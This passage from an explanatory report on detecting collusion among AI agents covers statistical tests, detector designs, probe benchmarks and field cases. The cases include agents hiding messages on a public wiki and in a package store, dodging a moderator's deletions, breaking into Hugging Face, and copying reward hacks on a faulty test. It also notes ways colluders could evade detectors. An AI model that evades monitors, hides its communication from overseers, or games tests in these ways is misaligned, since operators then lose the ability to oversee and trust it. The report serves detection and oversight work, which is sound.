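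An operator can apply this method only to models whose internals are accessible. Only the control carries over to action logs. It shows that agents with identical habits become independent once their inputs are independent.

### Holding constant what the agents can see

Separate inputs aren't possible in a game where agents share a world. Tessera and colleagues account for the shared situation in the calculation instead. Their measure of same-step coupling between agents i and j is

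I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ),

where A is an agent's action and O is what it can observe at that moment. If two cooks both walk to the stove whenever they see that the soup is ready, their actions are related overall but independent given what each can see. Two cooks who always take opposite sides of the kitchen, whatever they see, would still show dependence.

Current observations don't cover everything that agents share. Two agents with memory may both be acting on something they saw five steps earlier. The second measure, directed information from agent A to agent B, conditions on B's past but not on B's current observation. If a news item reaches A one minute before it reaches B, and both respond immediately, A's past predicts B's response better than B's own past does, even if B would have done the same without A. Tessera and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of causal influence in their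 decision rule, but they later acknowledge that all their measures quantify statistical dependence.

The experiments applied the measures to agents trained with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, with and without memory, and repeated the training ten times. The table breaks down the 37 scenarios by game.

| Game | Same-step coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
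| SMAX V1 (combat) | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (combat, varied units) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (agents that share a robot body) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game with turns) | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (kitchen, everything visible) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 (kitchen, some things hidden) | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Several results agree with how the games work. Hanabi showed no same-step coupling, as expected in a game where players take turns. In one particle game, a speaker knows the goal and a listener can learn it only from the speaker's messages. Directed information there was over 15 percent of the uncertainty that remained about an agent's action given its own past, higher than in the other two particle games. It was low in one of those two, where both agents had the relevant information at every step.

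The two versions of Overcooked come closest to a test with a known answer. Tessera and colleagues used a third measure, private information flow, which tests whether one agent's history and current observation help predict a second agent's action beyond what the second agent itself knows. In the first version, everyone sees everything, so no layout should have shown private information flow, but 20 percent did, perhaps because the estimates rely on short windows of history or because of noise. In the second version, whose designers hid information from some players, the share rose to 82 percent.

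The study lacks a set of unconnected agents. All the agents had trained together for a common reward, so a positive result was plausible in every scenario. The study therefore gives no false-positive rate, which is a serious omission given its lenient threshold. An obvious addition would be to pair agents from separate training runs in the same scenario, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did, and count how many pairs still pass after conditioning on their observations.

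### A detector designed for rival companies' agents

None of these experiments covers an operator who monitors agents from several companies, sees only part of their activity and faces colluders trying to avoid detection. Ghanem has published a detector design for that setting, but the paper labels its results as placeholders pending measurement, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

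The design combines five kinds of evidence:

- the mutual information between outputs and outcomes, described earlier
- the shuffle of agents' names, also described earlier
- changes in wording, compared with a model of ordinary messages
- the regularity of the gaps between messages and the rate of actions
- the variety in the sequence of tool calls and in the inputs to them

A classifier combines these into one score. Ghanem combines them because colluders who disguise their wording may still be detectable through their timing or tool use. Training and testing use different secret codes, because real colluders would have no reason to reuse a known one.

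The threshold comes from control episodes in which nobody colludes. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector raises an alarm only when the score exceeds the 99th percentile of the control scores. Honest agents in the control episodes share models, schedules and tasks, so their scores include the effects of a shared workload. A shuffled null lacks these effects because shuffling in time destroys them. At least 99 control episodes are needed to support a rate of 1 percent, and 999 to support Ghanem's other target of 0.1 percent. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the controls resemble the deployment. If the real work queue is more uneven than the one in the controls, honest agents will exceed the threshold too often.

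In the proposed experiment, the colluders also adapt after each round of detection, rewriting their code to get as much information through as they can while keeping their behaviour close to normal. Ghanem plans to report how detection changes over these rounds instead of one accuracy figure. The paper identifies spreading a message over several sessions as a practical way to evade current methods. A test that treats each session as a separate run would capture only a fragment of such a message each time.

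The meaning of any reported accuracy depends largely on the choice of honest episodes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes more demanding controls. Groups of language-model agents vote between two options, and in some groups a hidden subset colludes, using a private channel if it has more than one member. The honest groups include agents that coordinate legitimately in a private channel, agents that refuse instructions to collude, agents that openly state a preference, and groups with an open cost-based reason to choose the colluders' target.

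The mix of honest episodes matters because a false-alarm budget is an average over all of them. Suppose a detector raises no alarms in 900 ordinary honest episodes and 10 alarms in 100 episodes of legitimate private coordination. It meets a budget of 1 percent overall, but it would wrongly flag one in ten of the groups that most resemble colluders. Detection rates similarly depend on which collusive episodes are counted. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* distinguishes counting every attempt to collude from counting only successful ones, in which every colluder voted for the target. A detector that mainly responds to a lopsided vote could score well on successful collusion but miss the failed attempts, which an operator would also want to know about.

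## Field data from AI agents

In 2026, two groups of agents that OpenAI was training or testing left messages they had written to one another, and reading them is enough to see that some of the agents were coordinating. Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, offers much more data but no comparable way to check statistical findings.

### A wiki that became a message board

On 4 September 2026, four researchers calling themselves the Nightingale Collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to Import AI (2026), they had found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that said they were from OpenAI. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that each agent was taking a test that required figures from public statistics websites. The agent answered five or six variations of the same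 question, waiting between ten and ninety minutes before each new one. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write down the questions and its answers so that another agent still on the second question of the same task could prepare.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives a timeline. The first test edits appeared on 11 May, and a volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began removing them. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst of edits at the start of July.

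The moderator noticed spam, and the researchers listed kinds of public website where agents might be able to leave text, then looked for examples. Neither used a statistical test. Once the researchers had found the wiki, the purpose of the messages was clear. One message was "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third round of the test.

The researchers released 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages, with the text, username and time of each edit. An analyst could turn these into action streams, but the streams would be very short. De Marzo and colleagues studied the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test question. The median name was active for two hours, and the average name made five edits. Suppose two such names are active in the same 120 minutes and each edits in five of them. If they share two of those minutes, a test of that pair alone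 gives a p-value of about 0.013. But 1,201 names form 720,600 pairs, and after a Bonferroni correction the two would have to share all five minutes for the overlap to be significant.

Usernames also don't reliably identify agents, because an agent could rename itself and several agents could pick the same generic name. If one agent changed its name halfway through, it would leave two streams that never overlap, and the mutual information between them could look like dependence between two agents.

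Because edits surged in mid-June, a plain shuffle could make unconnected activity look coordinated. Nearly nine tenths of the edits fell in one week out of about six, so two unconnected streams that followed this pattern would coincide almost five times as often as the shuffle predicts. Part of the surge had nothing to do with the test. On the evening of 18 June, 753 names posted links to a government data set, and none of them ever wrote on a page about a test question. Over the whole log, any two of these names would look related because they did the same job on the same evening.

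The wiki is also only one channel. An agent that read a leaked answer would have used it in the test, but the public record doesn't include the test results. With them, an analyst could check whether agents did better on a question after someone posted its answer. If the tasks were comparable, pairing the posts about one task with the results from another would provide a trial-swap null.

### Testing pairs of edits

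Shariq Murtuza's *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* applies a permutation test to this record. It doesn't compute mutual information. The procedure is:

1. List every pair of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other.
2. Count the pairs in which the two edits came from different agents.
3. Shuffle the agents' names across the edits and count again, 2,000 times.

In the first version, all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents, with a p-value of about 0.0005. This result was meaningless because Murtuza had built the list with a filter that kept only such pairs, so the count was already at its maximum before the shuffling began. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the count equaled the length of the list.

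The corrected version listed pairs without using the names. It covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and excluded eight pages that almost everyone visited. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55 percent) came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled copies, which is evidence against coordination. Yet Murtuza also found that 4,320 of 13,692 revisions (31.6 percent) contained the language of relayed messages.

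Both findings can be true, because the test mostly measures how often an agent edits the same page more than once. If agent i made nᵢ of the N edits, two edits have different names after a shuffle with probability

1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The 606 agents made 6,467 edits. If each had made the same number, a random pair of edits would have a 99.85 percent chance of coming from two different agents, and only about 41 of the 27,162 pairs would come from a single agent. In the real record, 3,110 did. An agent that spends an hour adding links to a page produces many such pairs. Coordination between agents can hardly offset them, because the share of pairs from different agents can rise at most 0.15 percentage points above its expected value. Unequal numbers of edits would raise this limit slightly, but Murtuza describes the agents as nearly equal in size.

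Suppose agent A posts five notes on a page, and agent B reads them and posts five replies. The ten edits form 45 pairs, of which 25, or 56 percent, are between A and B. If 600 agents paired off like this on 300 pages, an average of 99.9 percent of the pairs in the shuffled copies would be between different agents. The test would show a strong tendency for agents to work alone, even though half of them were replying to the other half.

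Murtuza correctly interprets the result as a sign of long editing sessions by single agents. Shuffling agent names across the whole log breaks up these sessions, just as a plain shuffle breaks up the bursts in bursty streams. A better test would be to count each agent's unbroken run of edits on a page as one visit and check whether visits by different agents cluster.

The p-values say little about the size of either effect. They are the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow, 1/2,001 for the one-sided first version and 2/2,001 for the two-sided correction. The corrected p-value was the same at every activity threshold, even though the share of pairs by different agents varied widely:

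| Minimum edits per agent | Eight busiest general pages | Pairs | By different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | Excluded | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| 5 | Excluded | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | Excluded | 9,306 | 78.70% |
| 5 | Included | 556,513 | 95.17% |

The share falls as the threshold rises because agents that make more edits have more chances to follow one of their own. An agent with only one edit can't form a pair with itself.

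The figure of 31.6 percent depends on a keyword search. Murtuza first searched for general words such as "message" and "reply", which matched only 33 revisions. Murtuza then read a sample and found that the agents wrote about relays, cohorts and timers instead. A search for those terms matched the 4,320 revisions. All 132 matches checked contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This is good evidence that the agents were addressing one another, but it doesn't show how many of the messages other agents read or used.

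### Known responses to deletions

An analyst can verify some responses in the record, because the data link 62 revisions, made under 53 different names, to the specific deletions they reversed. The moderator made all the deletions, so these links don't show agents coordinating with one another. They could still be used to check a method, because if a test of dependence between deletions and edits missed these reversals, it would probably miss subtler responses too.

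Murtuza also compared the number of edits to each page in the seven days before and after a deletion. Pages had about 0.6 fewer edits afterwards on average (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷), which Murtuza interprets as deletion suppressing activity. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. De Marzo and colleagues found that the median page received all its edits within about an hour, so most pages would have gone quiet without a deletion. Only a comparison with surviving pages of the same age could separate the two explanations.

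### Pages that everyone visits

The last row of the table shows how eight pages can dominate an analysis. Including them multiplied the number of pairs by 20, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of edits. The wiki's front page alone had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. If new agents tend to arrive in waves and edit the front page first, they will have high mutual information there even if they never noticed one another.

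Murtuza at first removed these pages from every analysis. This also discarded the front page, which the agents had repeatedly vandalised and where some of their most quoted messages appeared. The final version excludes these pages only from analyses where the number of pairs matters.

De Marzo and colleagues offer a way to model the crowding instead of removing it. The wiki had no index, so a new agent could find pages only by guessing their names or reading the list of recent edits. When an agent added to a page it hadn't edited before, the probability that it chose a given page was close to that page's share of the last 100 edits. A page's recent visibility mattered far more than how many agents had already written there.

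They then simulated agents that followed only this rule. To choose each new page, a simulated agent created one with probability 0.26 and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 edits. At least five agents edited 19 percent of the simulated pages, compared with 21 percent of the real ones. At least 40 agents edited 0.5 percent of the simulated pages, compared with 0.7 percent of the real ones, a difference of one or two pages among the wiki's 679 pages about test questions.

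Agents with no task and no interest in one another's answers would therefore have crowded onto pages in much the same way. The simulation could provide a stricter null than shuffled names, just as Riedl's artificial group did for agents that only followed feedback. But it would treat imitation as background, and copying what others have just done is a form of coordination. The wiki's logs also show only what each agent could have seen, not what it read.

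### A checklist for agent logs

Murtuza turned the mistakes in the analysis into a checklist. Most of its advice also applies to tests of mutual information:

- Decide which pairs to test before looking at how they are related. An analyst who picks out the pairs or lags with the highest mutual information and then shuffles only those has repeated the circular test.
- Test in both directions and report which one the result supports. With mutual information, this means also reporting the observed and expected numbers of shared bins, which show whether the agents act together or avoid each other.
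- Allow an action to have several labels. Murtuza's first scheme gave each edit only the first label that fitted. One broad label absorbed most of the edits, and four rarer ones had counts of zero. A stream coded this way can't show dependence that involves the rare actions.
- Calculate each measure on the full record before filtering out inactive agents. Murtuza initially filtered first, which removed many of the short-lived agents that the analysis was meant to study.
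- Check that records from different files really match. Two files wrote the same page names differently, so at first none of the 5,217 deletions matched an edit. After the correction, 3,969 did.
- Read a sample of the actions behind every automatic label, especially those most likely to be wrong.

Failed matches are particularly dangerous in a test across channels. If none of an agent's purchases match its identity in the email log, its purchase stream will be empty and its mutual information with every other stream will be exactly zero. An operator could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the agent acts independently.

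### Bursts of comments on Moltbook

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, collected 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from Moltbook between 28 January and 26 February 2026. They defined a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes on posts, which involved an average of 8.8 agents and lasted about four minutes. Posts with an episode received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one, and appeared in snapshots of the forum's feeds about 3.4 times as often.

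The number of episodes was not compared with a shuffled null, and popular posts can meet the definition of an episode by chance. If unconnected agents comment on a post at random times, at an average rate of 20 an hour, there is at least an 80 percent chance that five of them will comment within ten minutes of each other during the first hour.

The sixfold difference in engagement is also partly built into the definition, because Mukherjee and colleagues count the comments and upvotes that make up an episode as early engagement. The average post in their data had 1.8 comments, so a post on which 8.8 agents comment within minutes already has about five times as many. They also report an average of 4.15 agents for the 13 episodes on comments, which is impossible under a definition that requires at least five.

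Part of the activity comes from agents with a common operator. The Moltbook creator's account on the social network X is linked to 2,328 of the 11,874 agents. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded accounts known to be connected with running the platform, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375.

Their data also show how much a result can depend on which posts the agents could see. The two agents that met most often, Subtext and cybercentry, took part in 211 of the same posts. Subtext wrote 2,204 comments and cybercentry wrote 1,671. If each comment had been on a different post, chosen at random from all 57,465, they would have met on about 64. The threefold excess resembles the one between A and B in the running example, but chance alone would produce about 211 meetings if both agents chose from the same 17,500 posts. The data include only 31 snapshots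 of the forum's feeds, far too few to reconstruct what each agent saw when it commented.

The study had no independent ground truth. Mukherjee and colleagues also used the platform's spam flags and bursts of engagement to label suspicious posts and agents. They call these labels weak because moderators miss some spam and flag some innocent posts, and no human reviewers checked the labels. They recommend treating a detected episode as a reason for people to look more closely.

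### Four accounts, twelve seconds apart

Li's timing study of Moltbook covers the platform's first two weeks, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments. Its clearest evidence of coordination involves four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected for the initial period. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps came on 5 February. The study found 877 posts with comments from at least two of the four accounts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6 percent of the gaps were under a minute.

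A rough baseline suggests this timing is far from chance. The accounts commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If each had waited an independent, exponentially distributed time with that mean, the median gap between two accounts would have been more than eight minutes, and only 8 percent of gaps would have been under a minute. The real delays may have followed a different distribution, with most comments arriving quickly and a few very late ones raising the average. Pairing one account's delay on one post with another account's delay on a different post would give a better baseline.

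Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts through a script. But Li found that each account's comments were more varied than a typical account's, and acknowledges that this counts against a single operator unless the operator deliberately used varied prompts. Separate scripts that checked the same list of new posts every few seconds could also have produced short gaps between comments. The timing is strong evidence that something linked the accounts, but weak evidence that the agents were responding to one another, because a script that triggered four agents in turn could produce the same pattern.

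Li also had no ground truth, since no posts were known to be autonomous or known to be prompted by a person. The main check was the forum's 44-hour outage, but Li's figures allow conflicting interpretations of it.

The largest burst of coordinated commenting that Li found on Moltbook is almost entirely absent from *MoltGraph*, a data set built for detecting coordination. The busiest of the four accounts behind the burst wrote 46,074 comments, but the most active agent in *MoltGraph* has only 2,760 posts and comments combined, even though its data cover the same day. Either the crawler missed the four accounts' comments or the platform had removed them before the crawl.

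### A package store used for messages

The second group of OpenAI agents communicated through a service that wasn't designed for messages. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents had begun leaving notes there in May, as files containing requests for help or information. In July they also put messages in directory names. These messages would have looked like ordinary file operations to anyone reviewing the store's activity by type.

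An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May, and responders who investigated a security alert on 27 June found that agents were using the store to exchange messages. The responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or appreciate its significance in early July.

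A test across channels can detect this kind of coordination only if the analyst includes the store as a channel. The list of channels should therefore cover every place where one agent can leave something that another can find, whatever its intended purpose. The list may never be complete. After the wiki became public, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Each added channel also increases the number of tests.

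Even with the right channel, the analyst needs to know which agent took each action. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the store, so a log that identified users only by credentials would have merged many agents into one stream. Task difficulty was also a likely common cause of similar behavior. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents stuck on impossible tasks were more likely to explore the store, whether or not they had heard from other agents.

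None of *MoltGraph*, Li's study, Murtuza's analysis and OpenAI's report measures mutual information between different agents' channels. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, includes a simpler comparison. The rate of messages peaked on 11 July, at about the same time as agent activity in the transcripts the investigators studied. A shuffle test would probably show that the two rates are dependent, but a busy day of evaluations would raise both even if no agent acted on a message. Finer timing might distinguish between these explanations, for example by showing that agents changed course just after a relevant message appeared. However, the investigators had to reconstruct the message timestamps, and Redwood Research warns that these may contain small errors, which would matter most for quick replies.

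## From dependence to a finding of collusion

Two agents may still show dependence after an analyst has accounted for bursts, drift and workload. To call this collusion, the analyst also needs evidence of three things: contact or mutual adjustment between the agents, a motive for acting together (an instruction, a reward or a goal of their own), and harm to somebody else. Mutual information is relevant only to the first.

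### What counts as collusion

Published definitions differ on which of the three they require. Mukherjee and colleagues require none of them. They define a coordination episode on Moltbook as near-simultaneous action on the same item, and add that such coordination is not inherently malicious, because fan communities can show the same pattern.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trace a stricter tradition. In 2023, Foxabbott and colleagues listed three usual components of collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at others' expense. They kept only the third, since the harm is the same without secrecy and it is unclear whether AI systems have intentions. Rose and colleagues object that even this version requires knowing what each agent values. In the attack on Hugging Face,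 they point out, no agent was worse off and the victim was an outside company. Their own definition has three conditions:

1. Communication: all members of the group have communicated with one another, directly, through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions.
2. Harmful action: the communication leads every member to do something that an outside party, such as the operator, regards as harmful.
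3. Causality: without the communication, the agents would not have done it.

Checking the third condition requires rerunning events with a message removed. This is rarely possible, so in practice Rose and colleagues drop the condition and accept a correlation instead. Under this weaker definition, the effects of a shared workload can again be mistaken for collusion. For example, two agents would meet it if they exchanged messages about something harmless and then both cut corners on the same impossible task.

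In everyday usage, the word "collusion" mainly implies harm. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that hardly anyone would say that friends "colluded" to plan a surprise party, even though they did so in secret. If that is right, a finding of collusion is partly a judgement about the outcome, which no statistic on two action streams can provide. An operator should therefore write down which joint actions are unacceptable before looking for them.

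### Parallel conduct in competition law

Competition lawyers have long had to distinguish agreement from similar behavior. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may change their prices together for years because each can read the other's sign. In American law, this "conscious parallelism" is not by itself an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging only parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy could not proceed.

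Courts look for "plus factors", facts that make independent action less plausible. These include records of contact and conduct that would have cost a firm money unless its rivals did the same, such as declining to bid for a profitable job nearby. An investigator can similarly ask whether an agent's action would have made sense, given its assigned task, if the other agent had not played its part.

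The sellers in Anthropic's simulated market matched prices by reading a public board. They communicated in Rose and colleagues' sense, because they observed each other's past actions. A court deciding whether to punish would want evidence of more than this observation, but an operator can redesign the board without proving an agreement.

### Imitation without agreement

Copying is the hardest case to classify. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

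A single cheat in that record, labelled as accepted, raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Because Vaid controlled the record, these differences show that exposure caused the increases.

Several results suggest that the agents were imitating a method or taking acceptance as permission, rather than joining a scheme. When the cheater endorsed the cheat in a chat message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 still copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

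Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated when the team record was empty and the instructions lacked that sentence. Two agents that both read the sentence could therefore cheat in the same way without seeing each other's work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If half the agents had a cheating neighbour, these rates would give 0.21 bits of mutual information between an agent's conduct and its neighbours'. That is eight times as much as between A and B in the running example. The test would easily detect this dependence, but it would not show whether the agents had copied their neighbours or conspired with them.

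Dependence between neighbours might not come from copying alone. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again contained a planted cheater. In logs pooled from both problems, neighbours would behave alike partly because they had worked on the same problem.

Agents that copy one another through a shared record can meet all three of Rose and colleagues' conditions without agreeing to anything. Removing those agents would do little good if their replacements read the same record, so the operator has to correct the record. In one experiment, where the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings worked better when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

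Most of these experiments started from a planted cheat, and all used programming tasks with a faulty test. Anderson notes that in the real Hugging Face incident, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Agents on the board may therefore have been similar before they made contact. To separate selection from influence, an investigator needs to know what each agent was doing before it first read another's message.

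### Records and outcomes

The most direct evidence of contact is a record of who wrote something and who read it. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged 1,902 runs of coding agents working alone or in teams of up to 16. They recorded every message, file write and file read, with its time and the agent responsible, except when agents opened or changed files through the command line. If A writes a file, B reads it and B then changes course, the log shows a possible route of influence that a log of messages alone would miss.

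Such records can also be evidence against collusion. In 244 further runs, Destefanis and Aste replaced the hidden test files with decoys, and agents still looked for them in about four fifths of the runs, although no prompt suggested it. All the runs used the same model, so an investigator who saw two separate teams do this should first suspect that the agents share a tendency to do it, not that they planned it together.

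Reading records takes time and access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Investigators cannot yet safely hand the job to another model. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* describes a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled to a partner through ordinary table talk. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusive, including the honest ones.

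A second kind of evidence is the damage to the group's task. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, define collusion as coordination by a subset of agents that steers the system away from its intended joint goal. Their basic measure is regret,

F(x*) − F(x),

where F is the group's joint score, x is what the agents did and x* is the best or normal outcome. If a team normally scores 100 and a suspected coalition's choices bring it down to 88, the regret is 12.

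A coalition can also help itself without lowering the total. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more credit it could have gained by changing only its own action, and subtract the coalition's average from everyone else's. If coalition members could have gained 1 more point each and the others 5, the coalition's advantage is 4. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually had an advantage, but the hospital's overall regret was no higher than in honest runs, so a monitor that tracked only the total would have missed them.

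In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude, and repeated this with 19 models. The pair's advantage rose for 11 models, while a language model that read the conversations raised its collusion score by a point or more (out of five) for only two. They interpret the gap as hidden collusion. But if the channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as fall, and it would rise for 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The evidence is stronger for pairs told to maximise their own reward. Their advantage rose for 15 models, and a rise for 15 or more would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time.

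Some agents also colluded only "on paper": they made plans in the chat but then chose harmless actions. An investigator who relied on messages alone would accuse them of damage they hadn't done. To use these measures, however, an operator needs an explicit joint goal, a credible account of normal performance and a suspected group. Nakamura and colleagues assume the coalition's members are known, so a screen for dependence could supply the candidates.

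### Looking inside the models

An operator who runs the models can also examine their internal activity. Rose and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate colluding agents from honest ones in committee discussions where two of four agents had secret instructions to steer the vote. They combined the agents' probe scores in five ways, such as taking the highest score or the gap between the top two and the rest.

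The table gives the best of the five AUROC results for each model on the NARCBench benchmark. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Committees, as in training | New kinds of task | Blackjack signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
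| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The new tasks included sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. Taking the best of five results overstates the performance an operator can expect, because the operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work. For GPT-OSS on blackjack, the five results ranged from 0.40 to 0.99.

A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. On the new tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best method for Llama detected only 38 percent of collusive runs. The probes did even worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a setting where agents sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.73 and three of the five were at chance. Rose and colleagues add that some of those agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

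In November 2026, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* pointed out that a probe could succeed in the earlier tests by recognising the instruction to collude, since every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. Its new benchmark added agents that refused to collude after receiving the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided against it. The NARCBench method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

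Training a new probe with refusers among the honest examples seemed to solve this, raising the AUROC to 1.00. But the AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed. The probe also flagged 59 percent of the episodes in which the instructed agents neither made a private deal nor voted for the colluders' option.

This is the shared-workload problem in another form. Like the busy ticket queue, the instruction separates one group of agents from the other whether or not they act on it, so a detector can respond to the instruction instead of to their conduct. Comparing colluders with refusers, who received the same instruction, holds the instruction fixed, just as a stratified shuffle holds workload fixed. Analyses of logs face the same problem. A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages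 and group size scored 0.88 when separating colluders from ordinary honest agents, but 0.54 when separating them from refusers.

Removing the instruction also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which could have lowered its score for other reasons. Another probe, trained on agents that had chosen freely under one prompt, still reached 0.73 after the same removal, so the models' internal activity carries some trace of the decision. It was a weak alarm, though, catching at most 45 percent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with 86 percent for the probe that mostly recognised the instruction.

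Recognising an instruction is still useful when the operator can't see it, such as when an attacker has slipped it into an agent's input. This supports a finding that the agent received a collusive goal, but an investigator would need the agent's actions to show that it pursued that goal. Messages alone often won't help, since in 57 percent of the committee attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

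### What to do after an alarm

An operator who can't fully investigate every dependent pair should start with the checks that take the least effort. If serious harm may already be under way, the operator should read the records before running any experiment.

1. Screen. Run the shuffle test on pairs and lags chosen in advance, then retest the flagged pairs on a fresh log.
2. Check against workload. Repeat the test with schedules, inputs and shared instructions held fixed. Where possible, compare the pair with agents that had the same model, tasks and channel access but no chance to make contact.
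3. Intervene. Copy the logs first, then change the timing or inputs, or plant an event, and see whether the dependence survives.
4. Read the records. Start where both agents acted, and trace what each had read beforehand. Mix in some unflagged cases and hide which are which. Vaid had readers check every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others without knowing the experimental condition. In the first experiment, they confirmed only 78 percent of the automatic flags.
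5. Decide. State separately what the evidence shows about contact, motive and harm, and choose a response that fits. Copying calls for a corrected record, a bad instruction for a new one, and a deliberate scheme for separating the agents.

These steps are possible only if the log is detailed enough. Each action needs a timestamp, a channel and an identity unique to one agent, not a credential shared by several. The log should cover reads as well as writes, including file access through the command line, and keep earlier versions of anything agents edit or delete. It should also record what the agents were responding to: their instructions, model versions, schedules, incoming tasks and outages.

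Two months is a reasonable minimum for retaining timestamps and identities, because detecting a weak link between bursty agents can take 26 days and retesting on fresh data doubles that. Message contents are more sensitive, because agents' emails and tickets contain other people's information. An operator could encrypt the contents and decrypt them only for pairs still under suspicion after the workload check.

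### Weighing the errors

A missed case can do serious harm. According to Oxford Engineering, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them then coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that agents posted on the wiki for about two months. A false accusation can also do harm, by getting agents shut down when they were usefully dividing up a job, or by damaging a supplier whose bidding agent did nothing wrong.

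Rose and colleagues express the trade-off as a weighted sum, c₀ × (false-alarm rate) + c₁ × (miss rate), where c₀ and c₁ are the costs of the two errors. For a decision about one pair, the operator also needs the probability q that this pair is colluding. Acting has the lower expected cost when

q > c₀/(c₀ + c₁).

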